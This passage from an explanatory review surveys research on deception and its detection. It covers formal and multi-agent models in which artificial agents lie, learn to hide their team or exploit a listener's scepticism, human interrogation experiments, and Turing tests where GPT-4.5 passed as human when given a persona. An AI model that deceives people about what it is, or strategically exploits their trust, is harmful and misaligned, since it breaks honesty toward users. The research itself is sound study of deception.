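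In the car example, a reckless dealer has skill and confidence of 0.8 each, and a sceptical buyer trusts it at 0.8. The dealer's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so it claims the BMW is safe. The buyer's trust is just high enough for a sceptic, so she believes the dealer and decides to buy.

Sarkadi and colleagues don't model where the three numbers come from. Multiplying them also matters, because the product can't be larger than the trust. A cautious Deceiver therefore lies only when trust is at least 0.75, which is enough to convince even a sceptic, so all its lies succeed. A reckless Deceiver lies only when trust is at least 0.25, so a credulous Interrogator believes all its lies. Lies fail only when a reckless Deceiver tells them to a sceptic.

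### A false belief that the Deceiver didn't try to cause

The paper works through one run in which a cautious Deceiver meets a sceptical Interrogator, with trust at 0.4 and skill and confidence both at 0.8. The Deceiver estimates its chance of lying successfully at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. That is well below 0.75, so it truthfully answers that p is false.

The Interrogator's trust is also below 0.75, so it assumes the answer is a lie. It therefore believes p and concludes q, which is the Deceiver's goal. In the car example, an honest dealer warns the buyer that the BMW isn't safe, and she buys it because she doesn't trust him.

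Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. They conclude that a sceptical attitude can hurt the Interrogator. The name is a little loose, since their definition of deception requires an intention. The Deceiver wanted the false belief but did nothing to bring it about.

The result depends on the rule that distrusting an answer means believing the opposite, and that rule is hard to defend. Suppose trust is the probability that the answer is true. A sceptic who trusts the dealer at 0.7 won't believe that the car is unsafe, because she requires at least 0.75. But she will believe that the car is safe, which has a probability of only 0.3. If she required 0.75 for both statements, she would believe the opposite only when her trust was 0.25 or less, and she would suspend judgement between 0.25 and 0.75. In the printed run, she would then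 reach no conclusion about the car and wouldn't be misled.

The next table keeps skill and confidence at 0.8, as in the printed run, and varies trust. At these settings, a cautious Deceiver never lies, because its estimate can't exceed 0.64. A reckless Deceiver lies once trust reaches about 0.39.

| Deceiver | Interrogator | Trust levels at which it ends up with a false belief | The same, if it suspends judgement whenever it distrusts an answer |
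|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Below 0.75 | None |
| Cautious | Credulous | Below 0.25 | None |
| Reckless | Sceptical | Below 0.39, or 0.75 and above | 0.75 and above |
| Reckless | Credulous | Below 0.25, or 0.39 and above | 0.39 and above |

Credulous Interrogators have the same problem at very low levels of trust. This result is in the paper's tables, although its discussion is mostly about sceptics. So the problem comes from the rule, which sceptics just apply more often.

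The drawback of suspending judgement is that the Interrogator still doesn't know whether the car is safe. It also does worse than a sceptic against a reckless Deceiver when trust is between 0.39 and 0.75, because the Deceiver lies in that range and a sceptic who believes the opposite gets the truth. The sceptic is right by luck, though, because its reaction depends only on how much it trusted the Deceiver before it asked, so it would have rejected a true answer in the same way.

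Believing the opposite also makes sense only for yes-or-no questions. If the detective disbelieves "I was at the cinema", she learns at most that the suspect was somewhere else, not that he was in the office.

Agents that learn to be sceptical behave more sensibly. Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, trained a buyer and a seller by reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and repeat those that earn more reward. The buyer's actions reveal its preferences to the seller, and each agent has a model of the other's reasoning. Buyers learned to distort these signals, and sellers learned to reinterpret some and discard others. Discarding a signal is a form of suspended judgement, and the sellers learned for themselves when doing so earned more reward.

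A smarter Deceiver could also deliberately exploit an Interrogator's scepticism. The Deceiver in the 2019 model already estimates how much the Interrogator trusts it, but its simulation ignores that estimate and assumes that the Interrogator will believe every answer. If it simulated the distrust too, it would find that it could deceive the Interrogator by telling the truth. Sarkadi described this kind of intended deception in 2018. Sarkadi and colleagues say that an agent would need a higher-order theory of mind to do this, and they leave it for later work.

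### Which models include detection?

In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi scored three models he had built with others on six properties: the 2018 car dealer, the 2019 model of trust, and another 2019 model about storytelling. All three can explain why a deception succeeded. The car dealer and trust models exist as working programs, and the trust model adds uncertainty and unintended deception. Only the storytelling model represents how an Interrogator might detect deception, but it has no working program.

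The trust model doesn't represent detection, even though one of its agents is called the Interrogator. Sarkadi's reason is that having a tendency to believe or disbelieve isn't the same as being able to detect deception. The Interrogator has only the tendency. It asks one question, never follows it up, and ends with the same opinion of the Deceiver's honesty that it started with.

The storytelling model is closer to an interview. The Deceiver tries to get the Interrogator to accept the story that emerges from their dialogue. Both agents use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's form of argument, in which evidence supports a claim through a general rule that may itself need backing. Each agent keeps a record of the arguments, attacks and backings it assumes the other has. A suspect could use such a record to choose an alibi that the detective can't attack. If he claimed to have been at the cinema,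 he would be safe only if his record included the fire alarm.

In all three models, the Deceiver can only talk. It can't, for example, plant a ticket stub in its coat pocket for the Interrogator to find. Sarkadi lists this as a problem for future work.

### Suspicion and excuses

Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, give the listener a way to react to a single argument. Each agent has two of Dung's graphs, one of the arguments it knows and one of the arguments it thinks its opponent knows. An argument is dishonest if the speaker's own graph doesn't support accepting it, usually because the speaker is hiding something that defeats it. It is suspicious if the listener's graph of what the speaker knows doesn't support accepting it.

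The three moves are asserting an argument, suspecting the other agent of hiding a counterargument, and giving an excuse. In the example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to Professor Charlie's laboratory. Bob likes generous professors and dislikes strict ones.

- Alice asserts that they should apply because Charlie is generous.
- Bob suspects her. She knows that Charlie is strict, he says, and she knows that he doesn't like strict professors.
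- Alice's excuse is that Charlie isn't strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a report that wasn't very good.
- Bob suspects her again, because he has heard that some students failed.

In the first version, Alice has no reply, and the dialogue ends with Bob regarding her as dishonest. But only her excuse was dishonest. She had a good answer to Bob's first suspicion: Charlie could help with his promotion even though he was strict. In the second version she gives that answer immediately, and Bob has nothing left to suspect. She can't go back to it in the first version because the rules make her answer his latest suspicion at once. Prakken's looser protocols would let her.

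In a third version, Alice answers the second suspicion by claiming that the failures are only a rumour and that the notice board showed everyone had passed. She knows a counterargument to this, but Bob doesn't know that she does. Two of her three arguments are dishonest, but as far as Bob can tell, she has answered everything.

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an agent who has just given an honest argument always has an honest excuse for it. Bob can suspect Alice only of hiding a counterargument that he thinks she knows, and the model assumes he is right that she knows it. If her original argument is honest, something in her own graph defeats the counterargument, and she can give that as her excuse. So if she can't give an excuse, her last argument was dishonest.

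This would be far better evidence than a contradiction in the examination game, where honest people can slip up too. But it works only because Bob is never wrong about what Alice knows, though he may not know all of it. Interrogators often make such mistakes. Suppose the detective tells an innocent man, "You know the alarm went off at twenty to nine", when the man had gone on Monday and never heard about the alarm. He may have no reply, and the proof doesn't cover his case. Takahashi and Yokohama say that models without the assumption still need investigating.

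They also give a condition under which a dishonest speaker escapes detection. Roughly, she needs a reply to every suspicion the listener could raise, and the listener must not know how to attack her last reply. A dishonest speaker who has more information than the listener can often meet this condition.

### What a liar has to keep track of

Alice's lies worked because she could keep producing replies. Sklar, Parsons and Davies had examined how an agent might do this in *When is it okay to lie?* They started from a dialogue system in which an agent can assert only what it can support with an acceptable argument, meaning one that survives every objection the agent knows about. That rule makes lying impossible, so they gave the agent an extra store of false beliefs to argue from.

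Call the speaker M and the listener U. M's private beliefs are Σ_M, and U's commitment store is CS_U. J_M is the set of things M pretends to believe. M can tell a lie q if

(S, ¬q) ∈ S(Σ_M ∪ CS_U) and (S′, q) ∈ S(Σ_M ∪ CS_U ∪ J_M)

where S(…) is the set of acceptable arguments that M can build from the beliefs in the brackets. In words, M's real beliefs and U's public statements support "not q", but they support q once M adds its invented beliefs. Sklar and colleagues couldn't just add a move called "lie", because the other agent sees which move M has made.

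If U challenges the lie, M replies with an argument that uses J_M. A suspect who claims to have been at the cinema might have a cash purchase and a seat near the back in his J_M. If the detective asks who sold him the ticket, he may have to invent a cashier as well. One lie can lead to a series of false commitments, any of which may conflict with something true that he needs to say later. J_M can also contain only q. Sklar and colleagues call this a barefaced lie, since M has no support to offer when U challenges it.

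M should also keep a separate store for each listener. Suppose the suspect told the detective that he was at the cinema and told his wife that he was working late. He has to remember which story he told to whom, and he is in trouble if his wife and the detective talk. The detective can exploit this by asking the wife the same question before the suspect can warn her.

Sklar and colleagues argue that inventing support for a lie is generally no harder computationally than finding real support for a truth, and may be easier in the short term. Their model fits Information Manipulation Theory 2 better than Interpersonal Deception Theory here, because it gives no reason to expect a liar's first answer to take more effort. Lying becomes harder later, as the number of invented beliefs grows.

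Their agents also lie for reasons other than doing harm. A teacher can give a wrong answer so that a student has to explain the right one, and a car buyer can understate how much she is willing to pay. The model doesn't include a listener who tries to catch the lie, so it offers little guidance on which questions would work best.

### When interrogation costs something

All of these models ignore the resources needed to ask questions. Real interrogations take time and money, and most of the benefit goes to people who didn't contribute to them. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated whole societies to see whether interrogation can survive under those conditions.

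The researchers used a public goods game. Each contributor pays 1 into a common pool, which stands for shared knowledge. The pool triples, and everybody who takes part gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. A society has 100 agents, and groups of five play at a time. Agents mostly copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch at random. Each simulation started with a society in which nobody contributed and ran for 100,000 games. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 simulations.

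Defectors openly refuse to contribute. Deceivers also keep their money but pretend to have paid, so ordinary punishers leave them alone. Loners stay out of the game and take a fixed 0.3. Both kinds of punisher contribute to the pool. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers pay a fixed fee in advance, even if there is nobody to punish.

Without deceivers, peer-punishers made up 99.8% of the population on average. With deceivers but no interrogation, their share fell to 13%. Defectors then made up 32% and deceivers 30%, so over three fifths of the population was taking from the pool without contributing.

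The researchers then introduced interrogators, who question cooperators and deceivers and punish the deceivers they catch. The costs for each side, before scaling them to the size of the group, are

deceiver's cost = (agents to fool) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill) + 0.8 × (interrogators) × (1 − skill)

interrogator's cost = 0.5 × (cooperators + deceivers) + 0.5 × (deceivers) × (1 − skill)

The simulation follows Interpersonal Deception Theory in dividing the deceiver's cost into cognitive load and leakage. Greater trust, measured as the share of the population that isn't openly defecting, lowers this cost. Sarkadi and colleagues take this idea from Timothy Levine's Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Skill is fixed at 0.5.

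With 40 cooperators and 20 deceivers, an interrogator's total cost is 35. Questioning deceivers accounts for 10 of this and punishing them for only 5. The other 20, more than half, comes from questioning honest cooperators, because the interrogator does not know whom to question.

Sarkadi and colleagues report that cooperation can recover if the same institution deals with both defection and deception, in a decentralised way and case by case. Their payoff formulas suggest why, and the table below applies them to a society of 99 agents of one type and a single newcomer who contributes nothing. Hybrid agents both interrogate and punish defectors. Pool hybrids pay the fixed fee, and peer hybrids pay for each case.

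| The other 99 agents | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-punishers | Deceiver | 2.97 | 1.97 |
| Interrogators | Defector | 2.97 | 1.97 |
| Pool hybrids | Deceiver | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Peer hybrids | Deceiver | 1.37 | 1.94 |
| Peer hybrids | Defector | 0.17 | 1.94 |

If the newcomer earns more than the others, they will tend to copy it. Peer-punishers do nothing about a deceiver, and interrogators do nothing about an open defector, so a society with only one of these types is easy to exploit. Pool hybrids deal with both, but they pay the fixed fee of 0.7 even when almost everyone is behaving, and a deceiver still earns slightly more than they do. Peer hybrids pay almost nothing when there is almost nobody to catch. These figures cover only the first newcomer, whereas the simulations follow mixed societies over many thousands of games.

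The model also favors interrogators by assuming that they never punish an honest agent by mistake. In the earlier example of a company that questions all its staff about a theft, most of those who failed were honest. If interrogators made that kind of mistake here, cooperators would be harmed, and some might switch to being loners if that left them better off. The interrogators don't really ask questions either, since a deceiver's risk of being caught is just one minus its skill.

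### Reasoning one level deeper

A Deceiver can easily fool a sceptic who it knows always believes the opposite of what it says. The Interrogator could then anticipate this, and so on. Researchers describe this reasoning using levels of theory of mind. A suspect with a first-order theory of mind thinks about what the detective believes, such as whether she knows what was on at the cinema. With a second-order one, he also thinks about what she believes about his beliefs, such as whether she thinks he has heard about the alarm.

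*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) uses the Evolutionary Deception Game, in which deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind compete in the same society. Sarkadi found that deception drives the emergence of higher levels of theory of mind in such societies. In this kind of arms race, deceivers have a reason to move up a level whenever investigators do, and investigators then have to move up again.

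Agents may not need many levels of theory of mind, however. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes agents that learn to hide which team they are on. Suppose a player on the red team can see a general. If red believes that the blue player knows this, red should expect certain moves to give its team away, but it may be able to make the same moves safely if it believes that blue is unaware of the general. Red therefore needs a second-order theory of mind, and the designers did not go beyond that level. They cite earlier findings that first- and second-order agents beat shallower opponents, while deeper reasoning adds little.

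These agents also had an easier task than a suspect does. They assumed that the other players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that everyone knows the set of strategies each team might be using. A suspect can't count on a detective to reason that way, and he may have no idea which tactics she uses.

A questioner who reasons one level below the deceiver has a more basic problem, because she can't simulate reasoning deeper than she can represent. His behaviour will be hard for her to interpret however long she watches him. Alon, Barnby and colleagues, including Sarkadi, have studied how such an agent could still detect the deception. If they are right that it can, an investigator doesn't always have to match the deceiver's depth of reasoning.

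Reasoning much more deeply than an opponent can also be a disadvantage. Alon and colleagues (2023), in *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, simulated competing agents that reasoned to different depths. When the depths were well matched, deep reasoning helped one side deceive successfully and made the other reasonably sceptical. When an agent's theory of mind was too sophisticated, it became paranoid and lost both trust and reward. A detective who reasoned this way might hear an innocent man say he was at the cinema, decide he said it because he knew she would check, and treat his cinema ticket as part of the deception.

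## Experiments with human interviewers

In Sarkadi's simulated societies, the programmers decided how easily an interrogator could catch a deceiver, but psychologists have to measure this in real people. They usually have some volunteers lie and others tell the truth, then count how often a judge can tell which is which. The results suggest that asking questions doesn't help much by itself, but a few questioning techniques help a lot.

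### Watching without asking

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Since they also judged 39% of true statements to be lies, a verdict of "lying" had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If 20% of suspects are lying, a suspect who receives that verdict has about a 23% chance of lying.

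People who judged a speaker's honesty from silent video did no better than chance. They did slightly better when they could also hear the speaker, and even a written transcript was more useful than silent video. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals were no more accurate than people without their experience. One possible reason, which Hartwig (2005) discusses in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, is that professionals rarely find out when they were wrong. A customs officer learns nothing about the travellers he decides not to search. If he stops a smuggler for a bad reason, the success may convince him that the reason was good.

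Hartwig describes a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues that examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that few had any connection with it, all of them weak. Liars were a little tenser and had higher voices, but an innocent person accused of theft may well be tense too. Levine (2018) notes that people in many cultures nevertheless believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests whether judges detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong signs or because there are hardly any good signs to rely on. Better training in what to look for could fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require questions that make liars and honest people behave differently.

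Ordinary conversation doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who talked to the speaker were no better at spotting lies than outside observers, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard. But Hartwig points out that interviewers in earlier comparisons with observers had to follow a script. She and her colleagues therefore let 30 police officers, with an average of almost 22 years' experience, question suspects however they liked. The suspects were students, some of whom had bought or sold fake drugs as part of the experiment.

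The officers had very different styles. Together they judged only 17 of the 30 suspects correctly, and they got the same score when they watched a colleague's interrogation on video. With so few cases, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, so the experiment doesn't rule out some ability, though it makes it unlikely that experience had made them very good.

### Keeping the evidence back

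In the alibi example, the detective asked whether the suspect had stayed to the end, and only then mentioned the fire alarm. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence. Hartwig notes that in many real interrogations the police start by revealing their evidence, and that some police manuals recommend this. But a guilty suspect who is told at the start that his fingerprints are on a briefcase can invent an innocent reason for touching it.

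A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the fingerprints has to decide how much to admit. Hartwig expected guilty suspects to leave anything incriminating out of their story and to deny it when asked about it directly. She expected innocent suspects to mention it freely because they thought they had nothing to hide.

To test this, she and her colleagues had some volunteers steal money from a briefcase in a shop and sent others, who were innocent, on an errand to the same shop that made them touch the briefcase. True evidence from witnesses and fingerprints therefore connected both groups to the scene. An interviewer then questioned 58 of these mock suspects, revealing the evidence either at the start or at the end. People who watched the recordings were right 61.7% of the time when the evidence was revealed at the end and 42.9% when it was revealed at the start.

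A second experiment tested whether interrogators could learn the technique. Half of 82 police trainees took a course of about three hours, and all 82 then questioned one mock suspect each. The course taught them to let the suspect tell the whole story first and then ask about the evidence without revealing it. For example, if a witness had seen the suspect's car near the crime scene, they would ask whether he had a car, what it looked like and where he had driven it that day. The other trainees had the same kind of case file but chose their own approach.

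The trained group judged 35 of 41 suspects correctly, or 85.4%, and the untrained group 23 of 41, or 56.1%. The percentages that Hartwig gives for each kind of suspect correspond to these counts:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Liars they judged to be lying | 18 of 21 | 11 of 20 |
| Truth-tellers they judged to be lying | 3 of 20 | 9 of 21 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "lying" verdict | 5.7 | 1.3 |

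The training helped innocent suspects as well as exposing guilty ones. Over 80% of the truth-tellers expected the interrogator to believe them, often because they thought their innocence was obvious. Untrained interrogators believed only 57% of the truth-tellers, while trained ones believed 85%.

Luck is a poor explanation for getting 35 out of 41 interviews right, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about once in 400,000 attempts. This sets the result apart from those Bond and DePaulo warned about, where researchers announce an accuracy of 70% or so as a breakthrough when the most likely explanation is luck in a small test. But 41 interviews are too few to measure the technique's accuracy precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

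The liars' behaviour also supports Hartwig's explanation. They contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interrogator questioned them, while the truth-tellers' stories fit the evidence equally well whether or not the interrogator was trained. Trained interrogators were more likely to call a suspect a liar when his story conflicted with the evidence, but untrained ones weren't. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what to look for in an answer rather than from better questions.

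Liars reported more mental effort than truth-tellers only when the interrogator had the training. The extra effort that Interpersonal Deception Theory predicts may therefore depend on what the questioner asks.

The technique is weaker if the suspect recognises it. A guilty man who thinks the police have fingerprints can admit to touching the briefcase and copy what an innocent person would say, just as Glazer and Rubinstein's manipulators try to copy acceptable applicants.

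### Questions that a pair hasn't rehearsed

Sometimes the questioner has two suspects but no evidence to hold back. Ben-Or and colleagues' mathematical version of this situation assumed that the pair had agreed on an answer to every question. Real pairs can't prepare for everything, so the questioner can look for a subject they forgot to discuss.

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tried this with pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together in a restaurant or were pretending that they had. The interviewer saw each person separately and began with questions that liars would expect, such as what they had done at the restaurant. She then asked about the order of events and where things were in the room, and had each person draw the layout.

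Two honest people can answer these questions from memory, while two liars have to invent answers and are unlikely to invent the same ones. As the researchers predicted, the liars' answers matched each other less well than the honest pairs' answers did, but only on the unexpected questions. Vrij and colleagues used the match between answers to classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly, and the drawings were particularly useful for this.

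This comparison also allows for some of the ordinary mistakes that make a single contradiction weak evidence. The honest pairs didn't have to agree about everything, only more than the liars did. A lying pair could still defeat the test by visiting the restaurant together on another day and describing that visit.

The restaurant questions are part of what psychologists call the cognitive approach, which tries to make lying harder or to bring out differences between the accounts of liars and truth-tellers. *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* also lists a supportive interviewer, deliberate mimicry of the interviewee and drawings among the approach's techniques. The case for unexpected questions is that liars prepare for the ones they expect, and preparation makes lying easier.

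Levine, Blair and Carpenter criticised the meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach in 2018, and Mac Giolla and Luke examined in 2021 whether the approach makes human observers more accurate. The restaurant experiment's 80% doesn't answer that question, because it measures how well agreement between answers separates liars from truth tellers. An interviewer who has to decide during the conversation may do worse. The figure is also "up to" 80%, the best result from several measures, which is partly luck and will often be lower in a new sample.

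Unexpected questions have also failed to separate liars from truth-tellers. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a networked computer, and others a harmless presentation program. Someone working with the researchers stopped them on the way and asked about their plans. Liars gave a cover story, but neither human coders nor an automated analysis found the cover stories less plausible or less detailed than the truthful answers. The unexpected questions produced longer answers but no difference between the groups.

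This counts against the broader claim that a surprising question exposes a liar by leaving him short of details. It doesn't directly contradict the restaurant result, because each participant was alone and talking about the future, so there was no second account to compare. CREST's *The Unexpected Questions Technique*, a guide from a British research centre on security threats, describes a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes but less about the process. A questioner who treated a lack of detail as a sign of lying would get different results depending on which she asked about.

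### Experts who choose their own questions

*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports by far the highest accuracy figures. Experts questioned people who might have cheated in a game and judged whether they had. One expert was right in all 33 of his interviews. Five others then conducted 89 interviews and were right in 97.8% of them.

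Students who only watched recordings of the interviews also did well, with 79.1% accuracy on the first expert's interviews and 93.6% on a random sample of the others. Levine and colleagues concluded that the experts' skill lay in getting useful information out of people rather than in observing them closely, since untrained viewers could use the same information.

The game had an important advantage over most lie detection experiments because nobody told the players to lie. According to Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), they chose whether to cheat, and 12% (about four of the 33) did so in the first experiment. An interviewer who believed everybody would therefore have been right 88% of the time, so the perfect score is less remarkable than it sounds.

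The second experiment had more cheaters. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that the five experts were federal agents, that players cheated in 40 of the 89 cases, and that 34 of the guilty players confessed. No innocent player did. Someone who accused only the players who confessed would have been right in 83 cases (93.3%) without having to detect a single lie. The agents were right in 87, so their judgement about the players who didn't confess added only four correct answers.

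Getting a guilty person to confess is still a useful skill. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, treats encouraging honest admissions as one of three parts of active detection, along with gathering facts to check and prompting signs of deception. But a player who admits to cheating in an experiment has much less to lose than a suspect who admits to a burglary. If far fewer burglars confess, the agents' accuracy will depend much more on the difficult cases, in which a guilty person doesn't confess, and the experiment had only six of those.

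Levine's *Active Deception Detection* reports that merely interacting with suspects or asking them questions gives results similar to passive observation. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), which describes Levine's work, gives a more modest accuracy of up to 77% for expert questioning. It reports 85% accuracy for withholding evidence, close to the result for Hartwig's trained interrogators.

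### Screening airline passengers

An airport security agent has only a few minutes with each passenger and usually has no evidence against them. In *Finding a needle in a haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) developed a way to question passengers under these conditions and tested it in working airports.

Ormerod and Dando had first observed how agents normally did the job. In one conversation, an agent asked a student what his father did. The student said his father had goods and moved them around. "Import and export," said the agent, and the student agreed. The agent had supplied the answer himself and so learned almost nothing about whether the story was true. In slides from 2015, Ormerod and Dando warn against resolving suspicions too readily and recommend explicitly testing what passengers say.

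Their method, controlled cognitive engagement, has three stages. The agent starts with friendly conversation to see how the passenger normally behaves. She then asks open, unpredictable questions to get him to commit to an account. Finally, she asks something he should be able to answer if the account is true. If he says he studies at a certain university, for instance, she might ask how he gets there from the station. After up to three rounds of this, she either clears him or selects him for further checks.

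Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* reports that 79 of 162 agents, chosen at random, received a week of classroom instruction and a week of on-the-job training in a new method. The others continued to look for suspicious behaviour. The researchers sent mock passengers with false stories through the airports and paid them about $95, or double that if they fooled an agent. Agents using the new method detected 66% of the deceptive passengers, compared with less than 5% for agents using the old one.

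This is impressive for a real workplace where almost everybody is honest. It suggests that questioning can work without a police interview room or a file of evidence. However, Science News says the researchers supplied the cover stories, while Ormerod and Dando's slides say the participants made up the lies. That could affect the result, because people can usually defend a story better if they have built it around something they know.

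The 66% also doesn't show how often agents selected honest passengers. If agents using the new method selected 5% of them, selection would have a likelihood ratio of about 13. If they selected 30%, the ratio would be only about 2. The slides don't give this false-alarm rate, but they report that agents have used the method on more than three million passengers. At a rate of 5%, agents would have selected about 150,000 honest people for further checks.

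The same gap makes the comparison with the old method harder to interpret. Agents using the old method caught fewer than one deceptive passenger in twenty, but they may have selected hardly anybody. Some of the improvement could then come from agents selecting more people under the new method, rather than from better questions. Ormerod and Dando also had a commercial interest in the new method, which they marketed through a company.

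### What mock crimes leave out

Researchers who stage a mock crime know for certain who is guilty, which they can rarely learn from police files. If they also decide at random who commits it, the guilty and innocent groups should be similar in other ways, such as how talkative or nervous they are. A difference in their answers is then good evidence that lying under that kind of questioning changes what people say.

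Outside the laboratory, people choose when to lie. Bad liars may confess or avoid the situation, while confident liars may seek out people who trust them. Bond and DePaulo similarly note that liars who can choose where to lie should prefer settings where people are most trusting. An experiment that assigns lies at random includes the bad liars too, so it may make detection look easier than it is.

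Levine and colleagues' game avoided this problem by letting people choose to cheat, but the cheaters and honest players may have differed from the start. For example, a player who takes risks might behave differently in an interview even when telling the truth. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence that lying caused the differences between the two groups' interviews.

The stakes are also much lower in an experiment. A murderer might show more fear than a student who took money from a briefcase, but may not be easier to catch. Comparing across experiments, Bond and DePaulo found no sign that motivation made liars easier to tell from truth-tellers. They did find that people with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on silent video, with viewers judging 47% of them truthful, compared with 54% of people without such a motive. High stakes may therefore make innocent people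 look guilty too.

Most experiments also use equal numbers of lies and truths. Levine points out that when judges tend to believe people, their accuracy rises with the share of honest statements. A judge with average hit rates would be right about 61% of the time if almost everybody were honest, without being any better at spotting lies. Accuracy alone can therefore be a very misleading way to compare an experiment with a 12% cheating rate to one with a 50% rate.

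For strategic use of evidence, the most important difference from real interrogations may be that the evidence in these experiments was accurate. In Hartwig's shop experiment, the fingerprints belonged to the suspect and the witnesses had seen him. Police evidence can be wrong, and a real suspect may have forgotten an ordinary visit to a shop by the time he is questioned. Both problems make an innocent person more likely to contradict the evidence, but we don't know from these experiments how much accuracy the technique would lose as a result.

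### Confessions from innocent people

The agents in Levine and colleagues' second experiment got 34 confessions, none of them false. This is encouraging, but only 49 interviews were with people who hadn't cheated. If 6% of innocent people would confess under the same questioning, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false confessions in 49 interviews. The experiment also provides little evidence about long, accusatory interrogations. According to The Jury Expert, an online publication about trials, most false confessions today come from people under psychological duress.

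After an innocent person confesses, police often check whether the confession contains details that only the culprit could know. This is a sensible test if the suspect had no other way of learning them. But an interrogator can give the details away without noticing. Suppose the interrogator asks, "Did you take the laptop from the drawer or from the desk?" and later, "Was the cleaner still there?" If the suspect then confesses, he can mention the cleaner whether or not he was in the office.

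Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) studied contamination, the leaking of crime details to suspects, in a mock crime experiment with 59 students. Investigators revealed details to both innocent and guilty suspects, and even the false confessions later included accurate information. The investigators had no outside incentive to get a confession, so the leaks weren't a deliberate attempt to frame anybody.

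In Hartwig's technique, the interrogator withholds the evidence so that she can later compare it with what the suspect says. Contamination occurs when she reveals the evidence instead, which gives an innocent suspect the details he needs to make a false confession convincing. She may then count the matching details as proof of his guilt.

People aren't good at recognising false confessions either. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, played students and police investigators recordings of ten prison inmates confessing to crimes. Half the confessions were true, and half were made up for the study. The students were generally more accurate, but the investigators were more confident and more inclined to think the inmates were guilty.

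Some evidence suggests that police can put less pressure on suspects without losing most of their confessions. Hartwig reviews research from before and after the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which changed the rules for questioning suspects in England and Wales in the 1980s. Researchers counted 165 persuasive tactics in 60 interrogations in 1979, and 42 in 68 interrogations in 1986. One large study before the Act found that 61% of suspects confessed or made some admission, and a later one found 59%.

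Other studies after the Act found rates of 46% and 55%, though they covered more serious cases, in which fewer suspects confess anyway. These are comparisons between different groups of suspects, so they can't show exactly what effect the change in tactics had. They also don't show how many confessions were true.

A recording of the whole interrogation can at least show where the details in a confession came from. In a second experiment, Alceste and colleagues played recordings to 499 people online. The listeners tended to think that suspects were guilty, but when they heard the interview as well as the confession, they were less inclined to think this of innocent suspects who had confessed. *Facts only the perpetrator could have known?* (2020) therefore recommends recording interrogations from start to finish.

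## People questioning artificial suspects

Human suspects forget things, get tired and pick up details from the people questioning them. With an artificial suspect, researchers can decide exactly what it knows and whether it may lie, and they can have hundreds of people question the same suspect. In most of these experiments, people did little better than guessing. In several of them, the answers contained clues, but the questioners missed or misread them.

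### Turing's imitation game

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly and may lie. Turing noted that writing that she is the real woman doesn't help her, since the man can write the same. Aryan's verdict games have this problem too. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

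The figure of 70% accuracy after five minutes, which people often treat as the pass mark, comes from a separate prediction about how well machines would be playing by around 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

Many modern versions use only one respondent, and the judge has to decide whether it is a person. *Who are you?* describes one in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges had five minutes. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to call GPT-4 a machine as to call a person one, so that verdict was very weak evidence that they were talking to GPT-4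 rather than a person.

In 2025 the same two researchers returned to Turing's three-party design. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which one was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and they picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% with the same instructions. They picked ELIZA in 23% and GPT-4o, which had no persona, in 21%.

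Judges who can't tell two respondents apart should pick each about half the time. These judges picked the wrong one in 73% of the GPT-4.5 games, so they must have noticed differences between the answers but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

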